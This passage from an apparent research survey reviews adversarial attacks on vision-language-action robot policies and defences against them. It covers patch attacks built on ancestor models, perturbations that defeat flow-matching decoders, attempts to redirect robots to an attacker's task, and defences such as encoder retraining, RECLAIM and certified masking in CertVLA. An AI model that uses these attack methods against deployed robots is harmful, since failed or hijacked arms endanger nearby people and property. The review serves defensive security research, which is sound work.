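The picture of an arm is a good test of the researchers' theory. It raised the OpenVLA Spatial model's failure rate to 66.2%, compared with 26.8% for random noise, so a second arm does seem to confuse that model. It had only a slight effect on UniVLA and CronusVLA.

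The patch may also transfer to UniVLA because UniVLA and OpenVLA were both built from the same model, Prismatic-7B. Besides imitating an arm, the patch disturbs vectors all over the image, with up to three times as much weight on the regions that get the most attention. When Fu and colleagues removed this disturbance but kept the imitation of an arm, the failure rate fell almost to its normal level. General damage to the shared representation may therefore matter as much as the false arm.

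The margin over earlier attacks also depends on who runs them. Fu and colleagues ran UADA on the three position dimensions, with patches made from real-world images, and measured failure rates of 28% to 49% on the four OpenVLA models. Wang and colleagues, who devised UADA, had reported 100% on all four suites.

### Seeing only the start of a run

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker see only the beginning of a run, usually the first 30 or 40 camera images with the robot's positions and actions. The attacker must then choose one patch for the rest of the run.

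The attacker still has extensive access to the victim's model, including its attention maps and the gradients needed to improve the patch, so this is not a transfer attack. It does address a similar objection, that attackers rarely know everything in advance.

The attacker places the patch where the model's attention is strongest. The patch then shifts the attention on nouns in the instruction, such as "bowl", and pushes the arm in a direction that would bend its path sharply. With 30 images, this gave an average "attack success rate" of 81.0% on OpenVLA, compared with 58.9% for UADA from the same images. With ten images, the rate fell to 58.7%.

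The paper defines this rate as the share of failed runs, but UADA's 12% on Long with ten images does not fit that definition, because OpenVLA fails about 46% of those runs without an attack. The researchers may have left out runs that fail anyway.

Outside a simulator, the robot would finish its run before the patch was ready. Making a patch for the Spatial suite took 51 seconds on an H100 processor, while the longest run allowed on Spatial lasts about 37 seconds at six actions per second, OpenVLA's speed on a consumer graphics card. To use the patch, the attacker would have to pause the robot or save the patch for a similar run.

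On a real arm, a printed patch 18 cm square lowered the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The researchers did not test an unoptimised patch of the same size.

### Using only the ancestor

Pang and colleagues give the attacker the least access. The attacker has the public model from which the robot's VLA was developed and some images and instructions typical of the robot's work, but no VLA of any kind.

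Their patch's first objective is to disrupt the vectors that the ancestor's visual part passes to its language model, and its second is to remove evidence of whatever the instruction mentions. To measure this evidence, the attacker compares vectors from a middle layer of the language model with the model's output vectors for words. If the vector for an image region closely matches the one for "bowl", the patch is optimised to weaken that match. The attack starts with the first objective alone and adds the second once the image vectors have changed enough.

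The patch covers 5% of the image at a random position. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the LIBERO suites. The researchers also rebuilt the two earlier attacks on the ancestor, without the parts that need a VLA.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75 | 93.08 |
| Plain grey | 48.15 | 74.35 |
| Random noise | 48.98 | 67.55 |
| EDPA, remade on the ancestor | 46.20 | 59.10 |
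| UPA-RFAS, remade on the ancestor | 41.50 | 55.85 |
| Both new objectives | 33.20 | 45.95 |

OpenVLA's success rate fell by about 36 points, but random noise alone accounts for 20 of them. The design of the patch accounts for the other 16 or so, and for about 22 of the 47 points lost on UniVLA.

A plain grey patch harmed OpenVLA's performance as much as a noise patch did, which suggests that a patch often works by covering something the robot needs to see, such as the gripper or the target object. Wang and colleagues kept their patches away from both, and random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate by only about five percentage points. In the EDPA study, which placed patches at random, noise raised it by 21 points. The effect of an unoptimised patch can therefore vary about fourfold on the same model at the same patch size, so each study needs its own control.

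The design helped most on Spatial, where the success rate was 27 percentage points lower than with random noise, compared with only eight points lower on Long. The choice of images hardly mattered, since patches made from real-world recordings left OpenVLA's success rate at 32.9%. An attacker may therefore not need pictures of the robot's workplace.

### Less related models

Pang and colleagues also attacked OpenVLA with patches made on two models that are not its ancestors.

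| Model used to make the patch | What it shares with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's success (%) | Points below random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | Direct ancestor | 33.2 | 15.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Language model, but not the visual encoder | 43.8 | 5.2 |
| PaliGemma-3B | Neither the language model nor the full visual encoder | 48.7 | 0.3 |

A shared language model is not enough for the attack to work, but without one the attack did no better than noise. An attacker therefore has to know or guess which public model the developers started from. A company could make this harder by not disclosing which model it used.

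Knowing which public model a robot's model was built from does not always help the attacker either. $\pi_{0.5}$ was built from PaliGemma-3B. It succeeded in 96.6% of trials without a patch, 94.6% with random noise, and 93.2% to 93.6% with the patches made on PaliGemma using both objectives.

### Whether flow matching smooths perturbations away

Pang and colleagues offer two reasons for this failure. Training changed a large share of PaliGemma's parameters, so the representation in $\pi_{0.5}$ may no longer resemble the original. They also believe that the many refinement steps of flow matching smooth out the perturbation before it reaches the robot.

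Flow matching seems to dampen small changes to the random numbers from which the decoder starts. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of attacks on a policy's stored parameters, found that the resulting change in the action was 16% to 38% as large as the change in those numbers in $\pi_0$, and 4% to 22% as large in $\pi_{0.5}$. The researchers caution that this does not show the decoder is what makes these policies hard to attack.

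A patch acts differently from a change in the starting noise, because the image influences every refinement step. Consider a simple decoder that has learned exactly one correct action $c(o)$ for each image $o$. Its direction at point $\tau$ of the refinement is

$$v(A^\tau, o) = \frac{c(o)-A^\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

With steps of 0.1, the last one starts at $\tau = 0.9$ and gives

$$A^{0.9} + 0.1\cdot\frac{c(o)-A^{0.9}}{0.1} = c(o).$$

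The final action no longer depends on the starting noise, but if a patch shifts $c(o)$ by 3 cm, the action also shifts by 3 cm. A decoder can therefore remove all differences in its starting noise and still pass on the full effect of a patch.

Attacks with full access to the victim test the explanation more directly. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, make faint changes to the whole camera image of $\pi_{0.5}$. Their attack tries to change both the actions the robot will carry out and the directions the decoder follows on the way there. With $a_h$ for the normal actions, $v_k$ for the normal directions and a prime for their values under attack, the main part of the objective to maximise is

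$$\sum_{h=1}^{5} \omega_h \,\|a'_h - a_h\|_2 \;+\; w\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\|v'_k - v_k\|_2 .$$

The weights $\omega_h$ add up to 1, and $w$ grows to at most 0.6 once the actions have moved far enough. For comparison, the researchers ran the same attack with $w = 0$, which ignores the refinement steps. The table gives the drop in success, in percentage points, on three tasks from the Spatial suite.

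| Task | Largest change to a pixel | Final actions only | Flow-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/255 | 98 | 98 |
| 1 | 2/255 | 87 | 91 |
| 1 | 1/255 | 17 | 38 |
| 2 | 2/255 | 22 | 35 |
| 3 | 2/255 | 43 | 47 |

At 3/255, both attacks made the robot fail nearly every time, while random noise did not lower its success rate. Flow matching evidently does not remove such perturbations, even when the attacker ignores how it works. Targeting the refinement steps helps the attacker mainly when the permitted change is very small.

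This attack is much stronger than a patch on a table because it computes a new perturbation for every decision, using 40 gradient steps each time. It shows that flow matching can't block perturbations in general, but not how much flow matching weakens a fixed patch.

The EDPA results fill part of that gap. On $\pi_0$, the failure rate was less than five points higher with a patch made on the base model than with random noise, but 27 points higher with a patch made on the victim's own encoder. The attacker's model can explain this difference, but the decoder cannot, because it uses flow matching in both cases. Ye and colleagues also redirected flow-matching policies to other tasks when they had full access to them. *DRIFT* (2026), which describes another white-box patch attack, attributes much of these policies' apparent robustness to the choice of attacks in earlier tests.

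One result fits neither of the two reasons. A UADA patch made on OpenVLA, which has a different ancestor from $\pi_{0.5}$, lowered the success of $\pi_{0.5}$ to between 82.9% and 87.7%, a larger drop than any patch made on the model's own ancestor caused. If the decoder smoothed out everything, it should have smoothed out this patch too. UADA patches often look like robot arms, which might help, but nobody has tested this on $\pi_{0.5}$.

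Changed representations are still the more likely reason that patches built on the ancestors of $\pi_{0.5}$ fail on it. Testing the same patches on the token-based $\pi_0$-FAST would help settle this, because if they failed there too, flow matching would not be needed to explain the result. Either way, a policy that resists patches from other models may still fail almost every time against an attacker who has its parameters.

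### Why these attacks aim at failure

None of these attacks is designed to make the robot do a chosen task, and all the main results are failure or success rates. The attack under partial observation is meant to steer the arm in a chosen direction, but only because a sharp bend is likely to spoil the movement.

An attacker who has only the ancestor model, the public model from which the robot's model was built, will find it especially hard to specify a chosen behaviour. The ancestor outputs words, so it has no motor command that the attacker could make more likely. The attacker can disrupt the robot's perception, but cannot work out from the ancestor how a particular arm will respond.

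Even a closely related robot policy is only a rough guide to how the target policy will respond. In the toy example, an attacker who wants to raise the action by 0.02 would calculate from the public model that $x_1$ must rise by 0.01. That change raises the fine-tuned policy's action by only 0.015. This may be enough to make the robot miss its object, but it isn't the action the attacker wanted, and an attacker without access to the robot can't see the error.

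Targeted attacks can transfer between models when the goal is only to change what a model perceives. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) covers attacks on vision-language models whose parameters the attacker does not have. The attacker optimises an image on several public encoders at once, so that it depends less on the quirks of any one of them. A similar attack might make a robot mistake one object for another, but that would be only a first step towards making the robot behave as the attacker chooses.

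VLA-Hijack suggests that if a policy really mistakes the patch for its own gripper, moving the patch should change the robot's movements predictably. For example, a patch to the left of the target should make the arm move right. Fu and colleagues expect systematic errors of this kind but measure only how often the robot fails.

The closest result to redirecting a robot policy with a transferred attack is the TRAP patch that still sometimes made a related version of MolmoAct do the attacker's task. But the attacker built that patch on a robot policy that could already do the task.

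## Defences and what they have been tested against

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far on policies with no defence. A defender can clean each camera image, train the policy to tolerate perturbations, find a patch and paint over it, or check how much an action depends on any one part of the image before the robot carries it out. Studies of these methods mainly measure how often the robot completes the user's task under attack, so they show little about what it does when it fails.

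### Cleaning the camera image

Wang and colleagues tested their patches on OpenVLA against four standard image-cleaning methods and concluded that the attack gets past most of them. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction leaves fewer shades of each colour. Median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and Gaussian noise adds random variation that may break up a carefully tuned pattern. The strongest settings tested were a JPEG quality of 10, 3 bits per colour channel and blur windows 9 pixels wide.

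Some of this cleaning works better against faint perturbations than against patches. Reducing a colour channel to 3 bits leaves eight levels, about 36 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A change of 4 on that scale, the limit in FreezeVLA's main tests, leaves about eight pixels in nine at the same level, so the reduction removes the change at those pixels. A patch can change a pixel from 40 to 220, and most of that difference remains.

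*Hidden in Plain Sight* gives figures for three of the methods against DURA's natural-looking patches. Under the strongest JPEG compression, OpenVLA still failed in 90% of trials and $\pi_0$-FAST in all of them. With reduced bit depth or added noise, the failure rates were 98% to 100%. The compression itself may have caused some of the failures in the JPEG trials, because the comparison rates (23% and 14%) are for ordinary images.

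The study also measured how often the robot output the attacker's chosen action. It did so almost as often with a defence as without one, and the rate fell most under the strongest JPEG compression and 3-bit colour. Cleaning therefore did little to help the robot do its task or to weaken the attacker's control.

These methods add little delay. Neither study describes adapting the patches to the cleaning step, but the patches mostly worked anyway. An attacker who included that step in the optimisation could expect to do at least as well.

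### Retraining the visual encoder

EDPA makes robots fail by changing the vectors that the visual encoder produces. As a defence, Xu and colleagues retrain the encoder so that an image with a patch produces nearly the same vectors as the image without it. Let $E_0$ be the original encoder, $E$ the one in training, $v$ a clean image and $v\oplus\delta$ the same image with a patch. The training minimises

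$$\tfrac12\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2+\tfrac12\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|^2 .$$

The first term preserves the encoder's normal behaviour, so the rest of the policy can stay as it is. The second trains the encoder to ignore the patch. EDPA keeps improving the patch against the current encoder throughout training, and restarts it from random noise every 1,000 steps so that the encoder doesn't learn to ignore only one pattern.

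The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| EDPA | 100.0 | 65.8 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |

Retraining the encoder made random patches almost harmless and barely reduced normal performance. Optimised patches still made the robot fail most of the time, and on Long it failed in 91% of trials under EDPA. The defence also helped against UADA and UPA, which were not used in the retraining. It adds no delay because the retrained encoder is the same size as the original.

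### Reusing a defence on another task

This retraining takes 50,000 steps, and a developer with many specialised policies would have to repeat it for each. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reuse the result by subtracting the original encoder's parameters from the retrained ones and adding the difference, a "defence update", to the encoder of a policy for other tasks.

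With EDPA patches in both camera views, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on Goal rose from 22.2% to 87.2% after the researchers added a single update learned on Spatial.

Combining several updates is less simple, because averaging can weaken them. Suppose one update is (10, 0) and another is (0, 10). Each has length 10, but their average, (5, 5), has a length of only 7.1. Zhang and colleagues keep the direction of the average and stretch it to the average length of the original updates:

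$$\Delta = \frac{\tfrac1M\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|}{\|\bar\Delta\|}\,\bar\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta_i$ are the $M$ updates and $\bar\Delta$ is their average. In the example this gives (7.1, 7.1).

The real updates from Spatial and Object were also nearly at right angles, so the formula made their average about 35% longer. The longer average raised success under attack from 76.6% to 95.4% on Goal and from 62.0% to 79.4% on Long. Adding both updates at full strength did worse than the plain average on both suites and lowered success without an attack.

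The method works only between policies that share an architecture and started from the same encoder parameters. It usually lowers normal performance only slightly, although $\pi_0$'s success rate on Long without a patch fell from 81.0% to 75.8%.

For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues used $\pi_0$ to control a PiPER arm on four tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition. Printed EDPA patches reduced average success from 68.0% to 20.3%. With updates from two other tasks, success under attack rose to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% achieved by retraining on the task itself. The physical results don't include the defended arm's success rate without a patch, so they don't show how much the defence lowers success in normal use.

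### Patches made for the defended policy

A defence can look much stronger than it is if researchers test it only with patches made for the undefended policy. Such a test is in effect a transfer attack. An attacker who knows about the defence can instead mount an adaptive attack by making a new patch for the defended policy.

The toy policy $a = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$ illustrates the difference. Its best perturbation shifts the action by 0.035. If a defence changes the policy to $-0.5x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$, the same perturbation shifts the action by only 0.005, so the defence seems to have removed six-sevenths of the effect. But a new perturbation, which lowers $x_1$ and raises the other two inputs, again shifts the action by 0.035, so the policy is no more robust than before.

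Xu and colleagues don't report making new patches against their retrained encoder, but Zhang and colleagues made them against both kinds of defence. They kept EDPA's objective and used the same number of optimisation steps as for the original patches. The table gives OpenVLA-OFT's success rates in percent, with patches in both camera views.

| Suite and defence | No patch | Patch made for the original policy | Patch made for the defended policy |
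|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, none | 97.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Goal, retrained encoder | 96.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Goal, transferred update | 97.2 | 95.4 | 81.2 |
| Long, none | 93.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Long, retrained encoder | 92.6 | 85.2 | 43.8 |
| Long, transferred update | 92.4 | 79.4 | 46.6 |

On Goal, both defences kept most of their effect against new patches. On Long, the retrained encoder nearly eliminated the effect of the old patches, but new ones made the robot fail in more than half of the trials. The defended policies still did far better against the new patches than the original policy did.

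An attacker can also change the attack's objective. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenVLA with AGSD, a patch attack that disrupts the model's attention. On Goal, OpenVLA with an encoder retrained on EDPA patches succeeded in 60.4% of trials under EDPA but only 2.8% under AGSD. Transferred updates had the same gap. With a different retraining method, SARF, the success rates were 74.6% under EDPA and 73.0% under AGSD. Since SARF and AGSD come from the same earlier study, EDPA is the more independent test of SARF.

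Results for the same defence can also vary between studies. In their own tests, Xu and colleagues got 26.1% rather than 60.4% with the same model, suite, attack and kind of retraining.

### Training on many kinds of disturbance

A policy trained against one attack may be unprepared for others, so a defender might train it on more kinds of disturbance. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) use 28 kinds, 12 for the instruction and 16 for the image. These include gibberish in the text, lookalike characters, rotated images, blocked views and sensor noise. The researchers keep some kinds out of training to test whether the policy is also robust to disturbances it has not seen.

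Xie and colleagues argue that training on clean and disturbed inputs together creates a conflict, because clean inputs train the policy to be sensitive to fine detail while disturbed inputs train it to ignore some of that detail. They therefore split the training into two stages.

The first stage starts with disturbed instructions and moves on to disturbed images. In each part, the disturbances become more frequent and more severe over three phases. Severity runs from 0 to 1. For a blocked view it is the share of the image covered, and for a rotation it is the angle divided by the largest angle allowed. The second stage uses only clean data, to restore any precision lost in the first stage.

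Xie and colleagues report these gains in task success:

| Policy | Disturbances used in training | New disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | up to 12.6% | up to 7.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.5% | 13.8% |
| $\pi_0$ | 16.5% | 5.6% |

It isn't entirely clear which disturbances were absent from training. The paper says "role spoofing", one way of injecting misleading text into the instruction, was reserved for testing, but also lists it as an example of what the second phase of text training adds.

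The larger limitation is that these disturbances are predefined, and no attacker searched for a version that would defeat the trained policy. The encoder retraining by Xu and colleagues, for example, made random patches almost harmless, but the robot still failed in about two-thirds of trials under the optimised EDPA attack. STRONG-VLA's gains are therefore better evidence of robustness to accidents and crude interference than to optimised attacks. Like the encoder retraining, STRONG-VLA adds no delay when the robot runs.

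### Finding a patch through the policy's attention

In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the policy unchanged and try to paint over the patch. They exploit the fact that many patches, as a side effect, draw the policy's attention away from the arm and the objects. High attention alone doesn't identify a patch, because the policy also attends to its gripper and whatever it is handling.

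RECLAIM works in four steps:

1. Every 20 control steps, it looks for areas that have held the policy's attention steadily. It uses the joint angles and the camera's position to work out where the arm appears in the image, and discounts attention there. This leaves up to five suspicious areas.
2. It edits each area in nine ways, for instance by filling it with grey, blurring it or extending the surrounding image into it, and runs the policy on the edited images.
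3. It scores each edit by how far attention to the area falls and how much more certain the policy becomes about its action. A different type of edit must also leave the policy attending to the rest of the scene in much the same way.
4. It keeps the best edit for the following steps, then compares it with new candidates at the next search.

If $m_0$ and $m$ are the shares of attention on the area before and after an edit, the score is

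$$J = \frac{m_0-m}{m_0} + 0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|},$$

where $\Delta H$ is the drop in the policy's uncertainty and $s$ is a scale set from normal images. Suppose filling an area with grey reduces its share of attention from 0.30 to 0.06, and uncertainty drops by exactly $s$. The first term is 0.8 and the second 0.15, for a score of 0.95.

The results depend heavily on which areas are edited and how. With UADA patches in view, RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate from zero to 52.9%. Filling all the suspicious areas with grey gave only 7.1%, presumably because this also hid things the robot needed to see.

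The table gives OpenVLA's success rates in percent over the four LIBERO suites.

| Image | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8 | 67.5 |
| Plain grey patch | 67.9 | 59.2 |
| UADA patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.6 | 61.3 |
| UADA | 0.0 | 52.9 |
| EDPA | 3.3 | 53.8 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.0 | 54.6 |
| UPA | 8.8 | 38.3 |

Without a patch, success fell only slightly overall, but on Long it fell from 50% to 30%. That comparison used only 20 runs per condition, but success on Long also fell by 25 points with each of the two harmless patches. The benefit also varies between policies. On NORA, another VLA, RECLAIM raised success under UADA only from 37.1% to 40.1%, compared with 61.3% with no patch or defence.

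Zhu and colleagues report that the average decision time rose from 265 to 549 milliseconds. This average is misleading for a moving robot because most decisions still take about 263 milliseconds, while each search takes 5.9 seconds. The robot would move for about five seconds, wait for nearly six, and repeat. A simulator can pause during the search, but people and objects around a real robot keep moving.

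The study reports testing RECLAIM only against patches from attacks designed without it in mind. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to keep attention on the patch low while still changing the robot's actions. Placing the patch near the arm might also help, because RECLAIM discounts attention there.

### Certifying an action

A tested defence may still fail against an attack that nobody has tried. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any patch that fits its assumptions can do. The attacker may change only one connected region in each camera view, which must fit inside a square of $P$ by $P$ pixels. The patch can have any colours, appear anywhere and move between decisions.

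The defence hides parts of the image with square masks. If the masks are $M$ pixels wide and their positions are $s$ pixels apart, at least one covers the whole patch as long as

$$P \le M-s+1 .$$

For example, masks 75 pixels wide at intervals of 38 pixels can cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide. The defender doesn't know which mask covers the patch, so CertVLA tests combinations of two:

1. It hides one region with mask $i$ and computes the policy's action $A_i$.
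2. It keeps mask $i$ in place, adds a second mask $j$ and computes the action $A_{ij}$. It repeats this for every possible second mask.
3. If every $A_{ij}$ is close enough to $A_i$, the robot carries out $A_i$, and the decision counts as certified. Otherwise, CertVLA tries another first mask.
4. If no first mask passes, the robot carries out the best remaining candidate without a certificate.

One of the second masks must cover the patch. With that mask, the policy outputs the same action as it would if there were no patch and the same two regions were hidden. Since $A_i$ had to be close to every $A_{ij}$, it must also be close to this patch-free action.

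To decide what counts as close, the researchers run the policy without attacks and record how much each second mask normally changes the action. They take the 95th percentile of these changes, $Q_{ij}$, and accept $A_i$ if

$$d(A_{ij},A_i)\le \tau\,Q_{ij}\quad\text{for every } j,$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero elsewhere in the method. The distance $d$ averages over all the numbers in the actions that the robot will carry out. In the main tests, the researchers set $\tau$ so that at least half of normal episodes should pass at every decision. A larger $\tau$ would certify more episodes but permit larger changes to the action.

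### A small example of the guarantee

Suppose the image has three regions, the policy outputs a single movement in centimetres, and the tolerance is 0.3 cm for every pair of masks. The patch is in the middle region. Without the patch, the policy would move the arm about 1 cm.

| First mask | Action with this mask | Left also hidden | Middle also hidden | Right also hidden | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
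| Left | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | No |
| Middle | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Right | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 | No |

With the left region hidden, the patch is still visible and the policy outputs 4.0 cm. Hiding the middle region as well changes the output to 1.1 cm, a difference far larger than the tolerance, so CertVLA rejects the 4.0 cm action. Only the action with the middle region hidden passes, and the arm moves 1.0 cm.

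An attacker who knows all this can redesign the patch but can't change the values in the "middle also hidden" column, because those are computed with the patch hidden. With the left region hidden, an action can therefore pass only if it is within 0.3 cm of 1.1 cm. With the right region hidden, it must be within 0.3 cm of 0.8 cm. Every certified movement in this example is therefore between 0.5 and 1.4 cm, whatever the patch looks like.

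### What the certificate does and doesn't promise

CertVLA guarantees that the action at each certified decision stays within a tolerance of a patch-free reference action, but the attacker can still choose within that tolerance. The reference may also differ from the policy's normal action, since two regions of the image are hidden.

The bound applies to an average, so one number can change more than the others. If an action has seven numbers and the gripper switches from fully open to fully closed while the rest stay the same, the distance is 1/7 of the maximum. Whether the certificate allows this depends on the tolerance for that pair of masks.

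Guaranteeing that the robot completes its task requires a further assumption, which Lu and colleagues call dual-mask rollout correctness. Under this assumption, every run in which all actions stay this close to patch-free ones ends in success. If the assumption holds for the task and policy, a fully certified run is certain to succeed, but the certificate doesn't establish that it holds. In the example, an attacker might add 0.4 cm to every movement, which would add up to 8 cm after 20 decisions if the policy never corrected for it.

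CertVLA's assumptions about the patch exclude several attacks described earlier. Its proof doesn't cover two separate patches in one view, a faint change to the whole image, an altered instruction or a patch larger than the chosen limit. In one set of tests, the limit was 38 by 38 pixels, which at the same image resolution would not cover the 50-by-50-pixel patches used in the EDPA and RECLAIM studies. Raising the limit lowered both overall and certified success.

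The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the LIBERO suites, under existing patch attacks and Tex3D's object textures. "Certified" means the robot completed the task and every decision passed.

| Policy | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned for masks | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
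| $\pi_0$ | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

With the defence, $\pi_0$'s success rate under patch attack was close to the 85.3% that Xu and colleagues measured with neither a patch nor a defence. OpenVLA succeeded more often under attack with the defence than it normally does without an attack, so the extra fine-tuning must explain part of its result.

The physical test is much weaker evidence. A $\pi_{0.5}$ policy completed nine of ten trials without a patch and four of ten with a patch. With CertVLA, it completed six of ten patched trials, three of them certified. Two additional successes in ten trials could easily be due to chance.

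The method needs many runs of the policy per decision. With 64 masks, one of the configurations tested, a certified decision takes at least 66 runs. In the worst case, when every first mask fails only at its last check, it takes 4,161 runs. At OpenVLA's speed of about six actions per second, 66 runs would take about 11 seconds one after another, though a defender could run many of them in parallel.

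The proof covers adaptive attackers, but only for certified decisions. An attacker could try to prevent certification so that the robot acts without a guarantee. This can't work if the mask that hides the patch would pass as the first mask in normal operation, because the patch can't affect that test. An attacker would look for places where hiding part of the scene makes the policy inconsistent even without a patch. The experiments use existing attacks that don't target this weakness. An operator could stop the robot whenever certification fails, but the robot would then also stop in some normal episodes.

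### Protection against a chosen behaviour

Most of these tests concern attacks that aim for any failure, and none of them involves task redirection.

| Defence | Added delay | Attacker adapted to it | Goal of the attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image cleaning | Small | No | Failure, or one fixed action |
| Encoder retraining | None | Yes, in tests by Zhang and colleagues | Failure |
| Transferred update | None | Yes, in simulation | Failure |
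| STRONG-VLA | None | No, disturbances predefined | None, disturbances not optimised |
| RECLAIM | 284 ms on average, in long pauses | No | Failure |
| CertVLA | At least 65 extra policy runs with 64 masks | Covered by proof if certified | Mainly failure |

Instruction preprocessing has been tested against task redirection by an attacker who searched again after each change. The check that compares a robot's plan with its instruction has not been tested this way against TRAP.

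A defence that protects against failure may not protect against targeted attacks. In reinforcement learning, training a policy to withstand attacks on its reward sometimes made it easier for an attacker to steer it towards a chosen behaviour. Encoder retraining has a better chance of helping against both, because it is meant to keep the policy's representation of the scene unchanged whatever the attacker's goal. But the AGSD results show that it may work only against patches similar to those used in training.

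A partial defence could also stop redirection more easily than it stops failure. A redirecting patch has to produce a long series of suitable actions, and a small disturbance can spoil that. Hiding the central tenth of a TRAP patch almost stopped it from redirecting MolmoAct. RECLAIM's edits covered 79% of the patch on average in the UADA tests, so they might work well against TRAP if RECLAIM could find its patches. An adaptive attacker could respond by optimising the patch with random parts hidden.

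CertVLA's bound is the same whatever the attacker's goal. If the user's task requires a movement to the right and the attacker's task requires a large movement to the left, a tight enough certificate rules out the attacker's movement. The certificate offers less protection when the two tasks need nearly the same movement, as when the arm starts to reach towards two objects side by side. A small change in its movement at that point might decide which object it picks up.

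A higher success rate doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in the remaining failures. Suppose that under a redirection attack, the robot completes the user's task in 20% of runs, the attacker's task in 40% and neither in 40%. A defence more than doubles success on the user's task, to 45%. If all the additional successes come from runs in which the robot would have completed neither task, it still completes the attacker's task in 40% of runs.

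The physical results have the same gap. With the transferred update, the PiPER arm still failed in 54% of attacked trials, and the success rates don't distinguish a missed grasp from a collision. Successful runs can also break safety limits, as some did in the *ANNIE* tests, and a defence scored only on completed tasks would get full credit for them.
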